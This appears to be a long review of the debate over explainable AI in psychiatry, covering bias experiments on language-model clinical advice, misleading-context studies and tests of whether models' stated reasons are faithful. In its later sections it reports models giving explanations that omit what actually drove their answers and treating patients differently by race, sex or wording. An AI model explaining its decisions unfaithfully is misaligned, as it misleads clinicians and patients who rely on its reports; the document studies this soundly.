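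London applies this to the pneumonia program that ranked patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The program correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and it would have misled only a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care. He thinks the developers needed a clearer statement of the task more than a readable model. But a readable model trained on the same patients had alerted them to the problem.

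Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. The objection applies even more strongly to language models. Every patient in the treatment group of a drug trial takes the same compound, but a language model can write a different answer each time it receives the same case, and its vendor can replace the model or rewrite its hidden instructions from one month to the next.

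A hospital could deal with part of the objection by keeping one version of the model, setting the temperature to 0 and repeating the tests after every update. The tests would still cover only a few of the ways doctors describe patients. If a tool makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 test cases, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about 1%, and that limit holds only for cases like those tested.

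Drugs are also given to patients who differ from those in the trials, but doctors can use what they know about a drug to anticipate problems. For example, they know how the kidneys clear lithium and at what blood level it becomes toxic, so they can foresee toxicity in a patient with poor kidney function. They have no comparable knowledge of where a language model will go wrong. Lithium is therefore less of a black box than London's argument requires, and a partial understanding of a language model might likewise help doctors predict failures that the tests missed.

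### Reliable programs and disputed diagnoses

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view they call computational reliabilism, which starts from the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. People can gather evidence that a program is such a process without following its steps. So a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an opaque program, such as one that calculates chemotherapy doses.

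Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools would help much. If a second program draws a decision tree to show how the first one classifies moles, the user must then trust that the tree represents the first program correctly, which is the same problem with a different program. But Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma's article is inconsistent, because it also calls transparency necessary for reliability.

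Developers can gather four kinds of evidence that the program is reliable. They can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data. They can analyze its robustness to learn whether a result depends on some accidental feature of the model. They can also review its record of successes and failures in use and ask experts to judge it.

Each kind of evidence is weaker when people dispute the diagnosis. To check whether the tool correctly recognizes bipolar disorder in women with short spells of high energy, researchers need to know which of the women have it. If the diagnoses on file are right for 80% of patients, a tool that was right about every patient would score 80% against them, and a tool that copied all the clinicians' mistakes would score 100%. Asking experts doesn't help if they disagree, and a record of past use helps only if it includes what later happened to the patients.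 Robustness is the easiest to test, since researchers can reword a case and see whether the advice changes, but consistent advice can still be wrong.

Durán and Jongsma mention that doctors dispute some diagnoses, and even whether certain illnesses exist. They treat this as a reason to deliberate after the result has come in, but it is also a reason to ask first what "reliable" means. Researchers could answer by testing the tool on an observable event, such as a full manic episode within two years. The tool might then be reliable in a clear sense, although it would forecast mania rather than determine what the woman has now.

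A reliable program can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly rates cancers as more serious among people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep rating those cancers as more serious, and some people may have unnecessary surgery.

Even a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors who both want to keep the baby safe may respond differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may accept the prediction, so knowing more about how the program made it might not help them agree.

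### Prediction before explanation in psychiatry

Dan Shipper, co-founder of the media company Every, goes further than London. Shipper, whose own obsessive-compulsive disorder went unrecognized for ten years, makes his case in a conversation with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, published by Every as *How AI Can Help Fix Our Brains*. He says early machine learning researchers tried to write rules for recognizing the letter A and failed because an A can look so many different ways. Neural networks succeeded by learning from examples. Shipper thinks mental disorders are similar, with too many interacting causes for any tidy theory. He therefore argues that psychiatry should in many cases give up on explanations, collect enormous amounts of data and train models to predict, for example, whether sertraline will help a given person.

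Aftab replied that researchers had been trying this for years. Some had reported accuracy of 90% or more in predicting suicide, but their models did much worse on other groups of people. He said the same of attempts to predict who would develop psychosis.

A figure of 90% can mislead even before anyone tests the model elsewhere. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 100,000 will die by suicide in the coming year. A model that flags 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else will flag 90 people who will die by suicide and 9,990 who will not, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags will be correct.

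Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, measured the loss that Aftab described. They trained models on data from separate clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to predict how patients would fare, then tested the models on trials not used in training. The models were highly accurate within the trial used to develop them but did no better than chance in other trials. Training on several trials combined to predict the outcomes of the one left out did not help.

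Shipper replied to Aftab that text prediction had also worked badly until developers used more data and larger models. He suspected that the psychiatric studies had relied on small datasets and on simple models that fitted the quirks of their samples. Aftab thought he was probably right and that the field was still at an early stage. The schizophrenia study does little to settle whether Shipper is right. It had five trials, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning based models found to have predictive abilities no better than chance*, far less data than a language model is trained on. But as Chekroud and colleagues note, data on medical outcomes are costly and scarce. Although the internet has plenty of text about antidepressants, it has very few records of who took which drug and how they fared.

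The result shows that one good test is not enough reason to trust a model, but it doesn't support requiring explanations. One of the methods in the study, elastic net regression, gives each variable a weight that people can read, and it failed too. Testing the models on new patients, as London recommends, revealed the failure.

### Consent, contesting, fairness and responsibility

Many who want clinical advice to be explainable are less concerned with accuracy than with what doctors owe patients. Their most familiar argument is about consent. A patient should be able to choose according to her own values, but a recommendation may already reflect someone else's. Véliz and colleagues describe a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy. If neither doctor nor patient can examine the basis for the advice, they can't easily tell whether it favours a longer life over less pain. On this argument,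 the patient therefore can't properly consent.

Durán and Jongsma reply that such a patient lacks a choice, and that an explanation of the algorithm would not give her one. They say the program should list several suitable treatments with their risks, and the doctor should discuss them with her. This would work quite well for the woman in the invented case, who can weigh the risks without understanding neural networks. Quetiapine often causes drowsiness and weight gain, and an antidepressant alone might set off a manic episode. Still, the order of the list may reflect a view about how much weight gain matters. A language model could have picked up that view from its training text or from raters' preferences, and the vendor may not know about it. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability fail to accommodate patients'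 interests.

Patients may be able to contest a decision without a full explanation of it. Freyer and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Ploug and Holm that patients should get enough information to dispute the advice: what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs and what part it played in the decision. If the woman learned that the tool had received the words "hardly slept", she might point out that she had a newborn at the time. The psychiatrist could then correct the case description and run the tool again without either of them needing to see inside the model.

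Rueda and colleagues disagree with London on grounds of fairness. They accept that accuracy matters most if the only aim is to get the greatest benefit from limited resources, but they argue that people are also owed a fair procedure. When two patients need one donated liver, the patient who doesn't get it is owed reasons. Without them, she can't tell whether the choice was arbitrary or biased, however accurate the program is. They conclude that such programs should be explainable, and add that developers don't always have to give up accuracy for this, since some recent medical systems have been both accurate and explainable.

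Their argument seems right for allocating livers, and it would apply to a program that ranked people for scarce psychiatric beds. It is less persuasive for drug advice, because giving the woman quetiapine doesn't take it away from anyone else. Explaining individual outputs also wouldn't reveal every kind of unfairness. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* (2024) considers a program that predicts depression in men and women, who have it at different rates. Developers would have to use a different cut-off for each sex to make the program equally good at detecting depression and ruling it out in both. A man and a woman with the same estimated risk could then get different results. With a single cut-off, one sex may suffer more errors than the other. Developers have to make that choice for the whole population, and the public can debate it only if developers disclose it.

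The argument from responsibility is that people can be responsible only for what they understand. If a doctor follows advice that nobody can explain and the patient is harmed, neither the doctor nor the developer seems fully responsible. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. The comparison is imperfect, since somebody at the manufacturer can explain an MRI scanner, but it shows that a doctor's responsibility can rest on knowing what a tool is for and when it fails. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel have suggested that a second clinician can give an opinion when the doctor and the program disagree.

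These arguments assume that a clinician makes the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### Explanations added after the answer

Developers often try to meet these demands with a separate method that explains a model's output after the model produces it. A common one, LIME, makes many small changes to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's output for similar cases. The doctor then sees a short list of the factors with the largest weights.

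In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that such lists can't justify a decision about an individual, because a justification would have to show why the model gave this output for this patient. They say current methods offer no reliable way to tell whether an explanation is about the patient or about how the model behaves in general. They caution against requiring explainability and conclude that developers should test models rigorously, both where they built them and elsewhere.

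McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, think that a program's explanations are harder to check in psychiatry. If a program reports a collapsed lung but highlights the patient's shoulder on the X-ray, a doctor can see that something is wrong. But if it predicts a high risk of suicide and gives "history of suicidality" as the reason, the explanation sounds sensible for almost any patient with such a history, and the doctor has no objective way to confirm that the history is contributing to this patient's present state.

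This example conflates the question of how the model works with the question of what causes the patient's distress. Deleting her history and rerunning the case would show whether the model relied on that history, but not whether the history matters to her present state. A psychiatrist might easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

McCradden and colleagues also worry that clinicians will believe a model over a patient. In one of their imagined cases, a patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department and asks for help with suicidal thoughts. A model rates the need as low because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the staff refer the patient elsewhere. In another, a patient shares a news story with a joke about jumping off a balcony. An app alerts the psychiatrist, who begins applying for a compulsory evaluation although the patient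 denies feeling suicidal. An explanation might not protect either patient, since "previous diagnosis" and "mentioned jumping" would both look like legitimate clinical reasons. McCradden and colleagues ask clinicians to practise epistemic humility, which includes taking the patient's account seriously and remembering the limits of the program and of their own expertise.

Hatherley and his co-authors defend post hoc explanations in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*. They grant that these methods only approximate what a model does, but argue that an approximation can still help doctors understand how the model behaves, make doctor and model more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The first two benefits can be measured, but the third depends on what doctors claim. An approximation could support a modest statement such as "The tool tends to recommend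 this drug when there is a history of hypomania." Ghassemi and colleagues say nobody can yet back up statements like "It recommended the drug because of your history."

### From explainability to understandability

Part of the disagreement is about what "explainable" means. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 original studies that claimed to offer explainable AI for mental health and found that few defined the term. Of the eight studies that used brain scans or recordings, only three made even a partial attempt to evaluate how people might use the explanations.

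Joyce and colleagues propose to replace explainability with understandability, which requires both transparency and interpretability. They split a model into two stages. The first turns the input *x* into a set of features, *f(x)*, and the second turns those features into the output:

y = g(f(x))

A model is transparent if its inputs and features correspond closely to how people understand them, or if the relationships between them have a clinical meaning. It is interpretable if people can describe the calculation it performs, if its parameters have a clinical meaning, or if its presentation lets a user explore how outputs vary with inputs.

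Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, meets all three conditions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Suppose such a model estimates the chance of bipolar disorder, and *s* is −1.5 for a patient with no past hypomania, which gives a probability of about 18%. If past hypomania has a weight of 1.1, it raises *s* to −0.4 and the probability to about 40%. The weight has a direct meaning, since adding 1.1 to *s* multiplies the odds by about three.

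Joyce and colleagues then tried their definitions on a study that used neural networks to recognize obsessive-compulsive disorder in brain scans. Two of its three designs worked directly on the scans and failed both tests. The third, which passed, first scored how abnormal each brain region looked, and a clinician could make sense of those scores.

A language model takes ordinary prose as input, which any psychiatrist can read, but its features are long lists of numbers with no evident clinical meaning, so it fails the test of transparency. Yet it arguably passes the test of interpretability, because a user can change a case as often as she likes and see how the advice changes. A standard that requires only one of the three conditions may therefore be too weak. The transparency test is more useful here, and it also gives interpretability research a clear goal, which is to find features inside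 the model that clinicians can recognize.

London's argument also applies to this proposal, because people who can read a model's weights may mistake them for causes and choose treatments accordingly. Joyce and colleagues could answer that they require a model to be valid and reliable as well as understandable, but making a model understandable doesn't by itself prevent that mistake.

### Whether human clinicians do any better

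Opponents of requiring explanations often accuse supporters of a double standard. They argue that nobody can inspect a psychiatrist's brain, and that the reasons a psychiatrist gives may be made up after the decision. If patients accept such reasons from people, they have no grounds for demanding more from a program.

Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at most about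 a quarter of the swaps. When they missed the swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had.

In 1986 John Kirwan and colleagues reported that rheumatologists could not accurately describe the rules that their own judgements of patients followed. Clinicians may also overrate those judgements. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at tasks on which statistical methods often do better. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* cites a 1970 review of predictions in psychopathology that found statistical methods at least as accurate as clinicians.

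This evidence defeats one argument for explainability, that programs should reveal the true causes of their decisions because clinicians do. A clinician's reasons are still useful because they let other people question a decision. If the psychiatrist says that the two spells of high energy count against an ordinary antidepressant, the woman can ask how certain that is and a colleague can dispute it, whether or not the spells first brought the drug to mind.

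A language model can also answer the patient's questions, often at greater length and more patiently. But it won't lose a licence or face a complaint for careless answers, and it won't detect that she has got worse unless someone has set it up to follow her case. The psychiatrist can examine her again, say in advance what would be a reason to stop the drug, and take responsibility for having prescribed it. To do that, the psychiatrist needs their own reasons for the choice, drawn from her history and the research on the drugs. The tool's recommendation would not be enough, even if it came with a paragraph of reasons.

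## Experiments that change the case and watch the advice

Researchers have altered details in thousands of cases and compared the answers to find out which facts affect a model's advice. Some details that changed the advice had no obvious medical relevance.

### Telling an effect from chance

In the invented case, the psychiatrist could replace "woman" with "man" and leave every other word alone. Because the program samples its words at random, one run of each version proves very little. Suppose the psychiatrist runs each version 100 times, and the tool recommends quetiapine 60 times for the woman and 48 times for the man. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the uncertainty in the difference is:

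standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The standard error here is about 7 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the 12-point difference, from −2 to 26, so the patient's sex may have made no difference. If 400 runs of each version gave the same percentages, the range would be 5 to 19 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

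At a low temperature, repeated runs mostly agree. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 192 written cases to eight models at temperatures of 0 and 0.1. The two diagnoses matched 97.5% of the time. They used 0.1 in their main experiment because several providers don't guarantee identical answers even at 0.

Repeating a single case shows only how the tool handles that case, so researchers also need many different cases. A useful comparison is a change that should not matter, such as changing the woman's job from teacher to accountant. If that shifts the advice as much as changing her sex does, the tool may just be unstable.

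### Labels in emergency cases

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different descriptions of the patient, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. All nine recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

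In the most striking result, the same article reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than for other groups. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* gives the same ratio but compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated, which is a different claim because someone must judge how many of the patients needed an assessment. The ratio also leaves out the starting rate, which matters because a rise from 1% to 6% would affect far fewer patients than a rise from 10% to 60%.

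A similar experiment found much smaller effects. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* used ten models, 34 versions of the patient and 136,000 responses. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high when the patient had a low income, and 1.63 times as high when the patient was Black and homeless. If the models had recommended an assessment for 20% of patients without a label, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they recommended one for about 27% of patients with the low-income label.

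### Race and sex in psychiatric cases

Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, tested ten psychiatric cases on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3. Each case had one version that did not mention race, one that implied it with a name that research links with the Black population (TechTarget, *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*), and one that stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the answers for bias.

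Diagnoses changed little, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case implied or stated the patient's race. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated that the patient was Black. Claude suggested guardianship for a depressed patient only when the case stated that the patient was Black. NewMes-15 scored worst for bias and Gemini scored best.

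The study collected 120 outputs from ten cases, four models and three versions of each case, so it sampled each combination only once. The guardianship advice might therefore have been a rare answer that the model would have given just as often without any mention of race. The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, but it rests on ten cases and the judgement of two raters. These results justify a larger test, but they are too limited to give a good estimate of how big the problem is.

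McCalla and colleagues ran a much larger test of diagnosis. They wrote 1,152 short cases about anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict their food and fear gaining weight. Half plainly met the criteria, and the other half were ambiguous enough that depression was also a reasonable diagnosis. They varied the opening description by the patient's sex, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, all older than today's leading models. Each model had to reply with only a single diagnosis.

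In the plain cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients (a gender-neutral word for Latino and Latina). They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients and 25.4% of White patients. The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to be diagnosed with depression, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The diagnosis was about two and a half times as common among Black patients.

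The racial difference in the overall figures was also reversed among males. When the team let the effect of race differ by sex, Black males had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White males had, so the excess among Black patients came from females. Across 720 cases, none of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White female patient, although the overall rate implies that they diagnosed it in about half of the White males.

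McCalla and colleagues treat the zero as a statistical difficulty, but the models' complete agreement here is odd because they often disagreed with one another about the ambiguous cases. An accidental difference in the clinical text might explain the agreement. The team reports that the text was identical within each matched pair and has made all the cases public, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the sizes of these effects are less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest.

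A patient's history can also mislead a model. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* added traumatic events to cases of other disorders to see whether models would wrongly diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude always chose the correct diagnosis when they had to pick only one. Llama chose post-traumatic stress disorder in 37.5% of obsessive-compulsive disorder cases, and made this mistake only when the trauma was sexual.

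### When a difference may be justified

McCalla and colleagues call a model fair when its output would stay the same if the patient belonged to a different group. That standard is too strict for some medical questions. Valproate, a drug for bipolar disorder, can seriously harm a developing baby, so a good tool should be less likely to recommend it for the 34-year-old woman than for a man of the same age.

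Groups can also differ in how common a disorder is. Suppose that 20% of the women and 5% of the men referred to a clinic with certain complaints have an eating disorder, and that a particular set of symptoms multiplies the odds by four in either sex. The odds for a woman with those symptoms rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. For a man they rise from about 0.05 to 0.21, a probability of about 17%. A model that gave a man and a woman with identical symptoms the same estimate would therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

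This defence depends on accurate base rates, which clinical records may not provide. If doctors overlook anorexia in men, their records will make it look rarer in men than it is. Surveys that examine people whether or not they have sought treatment are a better source.

Base rates don't justify the main results of the eating disorder study. Anorexia is more common in women, but the models diagnosed it in 29.8% of the male patients and 17.5% of the female patients. McCalla and colleagues suggest that training against gender stereotypes may have suppressed real differences between the sexes, but they did not test this. US household surveys have generally found that depression is no more common among Black people than among White people, so base rates also give no obvious reason to diagnose it much more often in Black patients with the same symptoms.

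The recommendations for LGBTQIA+ patients are harder to judge. These groups have higher average rates of depression, which could justify asking about mood a little more readily, but hardly a sixfold difference in recommendations among people who came to an emergency department with the same complaint. An extra question also burdens a patient much less than a referral for a psychiatric assessment, which could delay treatment of a physical illness.

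### Results that disagree

Some researchers have looked for demographic bias and found little. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, includes 11 studies of race and ethnicity, and their results were mixed. One found that GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented groups, and another found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of the patient's race or sex. A study in China, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, found that the model Qwen suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients.

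Newer models have shown fairly little racial bias in radiology. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in accuracy on written cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences, with odds ratios between 0.87 and 1.10. The researchers made 108 such comparisons, so without a correction for multiple comparisons, about five would be expected to cross the usual significance threshold by chance.

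The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. McCalla and colleagues found no effect of race when the symptoms determined the diagnosis and large effects when they did not. A label such as race may have little influence on radiology cases with one correct answer. It can often have much more influence on psychiatric cases, so a good result in radiology is weak evidence that the same model would treat psychiatric patients equally.

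### Typing errors and tone

In *The Medium Is the Message*, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic language to patients' messages while keeping the clinical content the same. These changes made models' treatment recommendations less consistent and made the models more likely to recommend managing at home. A person who writes poorly, or in a second language, might therefore get worse advice than someone with the same illness who writes well.

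Human readers may also react to tone, so a fair test needs a human comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) examines how such changes affect the decisions of both people and clinical language models.

In psychiatry it is harder to decide which changes are irrelevant. An extra space means nothing, but a long, excited message that jumps between topics may be a sign of mania. If such a message from the woman made the tool more likely to suggest bipolar disorder, the tool might be responding to a real symptom. Researchers testing wording in psychiatric cases would need clinicians to decide beforehand which changes carry information about the patient's state.

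### Misleading statements in the record

A clinical tool may also read old notes, some of which will be wrong. A hasty diagnosis can pass from one note to the next until it looks like established history. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions to study how false statements affect a model's answers.

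Each question appeared in five forms. One was unchanged, and the other four each ended with an added sentence. That sentence either made a clinical claim supporting an option or simply asserted that the option was correct, and the option was either right or wrong. The team tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The figures below show how often each model chose the wrong option that the added sentence favoured.

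| | After a false clinical claim | After a bare false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The models rarely chose those options when no sentence was added. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% after a false claim and to 13% after a false assertion. The false claims misled GPT-5.4 much less than they misled the smaller models, but a bare assertion still led it to the wrong option about half the time.

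The effect of a false assertion depended on its apparent source. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points when it seemed to come from an authority, by 53 points when it had no particular source, and by only 4 points when it seemed to come from the patient. Some deference to authority is reasonable, since a senior colleague who names a diagnosis usually has grounds for it. But the pattern is worrying for psychiatry, where the patient often knows most about the relevant facts. If an old note wrongly said that the woman had ordinary depression and she disagreed, a tool that behaved this way might follow the note. The experiment did not test that conflict directly, and its questions covered medicine in general.

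Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This reasoning usually mentioned the added sentence, though the final answers often didn't. They then took 40 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 that led to the wrong option without mentioning the sentence. They cut each piece off at various points, added the first part to the original question, without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still chose the wrong option, the influence must have come through the reasoning it had already written.

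When a question included a false clinical claim, the wrong option typically reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the reasoning, compared with about 72% for a bare assertion of the wrong answer. This suggests that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an asserted answer takes effect near the end. But a model may ordinarily settle on an answer late, and the team could not rule this out because it had no comparable reasoning from questions without misleading sentences.

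### Routes and untested details

When researchers change only one detail of a case and the advice shifts by more than chance would explain, the change in that detail caused the shift. They can also measure the average size of the shift, but an average may hide changes that cancel out. For example, if changing the patient's sex switches the recommendation from quetiapine to sertraline for ten patients and from sertraline to quetiapine for ten others, the total for each drug stays the same even though the advice changed for 20 patients.

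The result doesn't show how the detail changed the advice. If the tool stops recommending quetiapine when the patient is changed from a woman to a man, it might be assigning bipolar disorder a lower probability, or it might have learned to weigh side effects differently for men. Asking for a diagnosis as well as a drug could help distinguish these explanations, but many others would remain. McCalla and colleagues hypothesize that the bias they found comes from the training text or from the people who rated the models' answers.

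Researchers also cannot test everything. A case with 20 details that could each be present or absent has 2²⁰ versions, or more than a million, before anyone rewords a sentence. An experiment on race does not show whether the tool also reacts to the patient's job, and effects can depend on combinations of details, as they did with race and sex in the eating disorder study. The models also change. By the time McCalla and colleagues ran their temperature check, the provider had retired both Claude versions they had tested.

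## Experiments on whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The psychiatrist could also ask the tool why it chose quetiapine. The software would add the question to the conversation, and the model would generate a reply the same way it generated the advice. Nothing would check the reply against the computation behind the advice. The training text contains many sentences that connect spells of high energy with bipolar disorder, so the model can easily produce another one, whether or not the spells affected its choice of drug.

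An explanation that the model writes after naming a drug can't have influenced the choice of drug. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the input for it, so it may change the answer, but the model might also have given the same answer without it.

To test faithfulness, researchers alter the case again and compare the facts that change the answer with the facts that the explanation cites.

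### A score for faithfulness

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) quantify this comparison. They treat a question as a set of concepts, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A second language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. They then estimate two quantities for each concept.

The actual effect is how far the answers shift when the concept changes. The model answers the original question and the altered one many times. If p(y) is the share of runs that give answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is the share for the altered one, then:

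effect = Σ_y p′(y) × ln( p′(y) / p(y) )

The effect is 0 when the shares stay the same, and it grows as the difference between them grows. Suppose the tool recommends quetiapine in 90% of runs on the woman's full history and sertraline in the other 10%. When the two spells are removed, it recommends each drug in half of the runs. The effect of the spells is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.5. If there are several altered versions, the team averages their effects.

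The implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that give the concept as a reason for the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the actual and implied effects across all the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A negative score means the explanations tend to cite the concepts that affect the answer least.

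These invented figures show how the score works for the woman's case:

| Concept | Actual effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Past high-energy spells | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Low mood | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Sex | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Tiredness | 0.02 | 0.1 |

If a is the actual effect, e is the implied effect, and ā and ē are their averages (0.2175 and 0.475), the correlation is:

r = Σ(a − ā)(e − ē) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(e − ē)² ) = 0.109 / √(0.154 × 0.568) ≈ 0.37

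The explanations are right about the spells and the tiredness. They cite low mood 80% of the time, although it hardly affects the advice. The patient's sex has the second-largest effect, but the explanations mention it only 10% of the time. A psychiatrist reading them would have little reason to suspect that the tool might advise a man differently.

The single score can hide this problem. If the explanations cited low mood only 10% of the time and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 0.83, but the explanations would conceal the influence of sex as much as before. Someone deciding whether to use the tool would learn more from the four rows than from the score.

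Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman over the man 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. In its explanations, it cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

### The results on medical questions

For their medical experiment, Matton and colleagues took 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. They removed concepts from the cases instead of changing them, because it is hard to say what a slightly different test result should mean. Each model answered each version 50 times. A single question contains too few concepts for a reliable correlation, so they combined the questions in a statistical model.

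| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by score. The newest of the three dates from June 2024, so the scores are also weak evidence about the models a hospital might buy now. The method is still useful because anyone with access to a newer model can repeat it.

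One of the questions was psychiatric. It was about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and hospital meals. Removing her mental state on arrival from the question changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than removing anything else, with an effect of 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned her mental state. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. The score was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22.

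The large effect in this example may come from removing a strong clue to the diagnosis. The sentence that describes her as "alert and oriented" also says she was anorexic, and the second model may have cut the whole sentence. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting sometimes contained errors and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

### Deleting the facts that a model quotes

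In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test on newer models. They gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to reason in at most five steps and quote the words of the question that each step relied on. The team then blacked out one quotation at a time and ran the question again.

Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Accuracy was between 86% and 92% on the intact questions and fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the stated reasoning was justification after the fact.

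But an honest explanation could produce the same result. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a raised level of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A doctor may rely on all three for the diagnosis, but would still make it if any one were missing. Exam questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. Deleting related facts together would be a stronger test.

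They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT got 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so the first rate is based on 8 questions and the second on 92. Over all the questions, the deletions slightly lowered accuracy. A model is also more likely to be unsure when it is wrong, and then almost any disturbance might change its answer.

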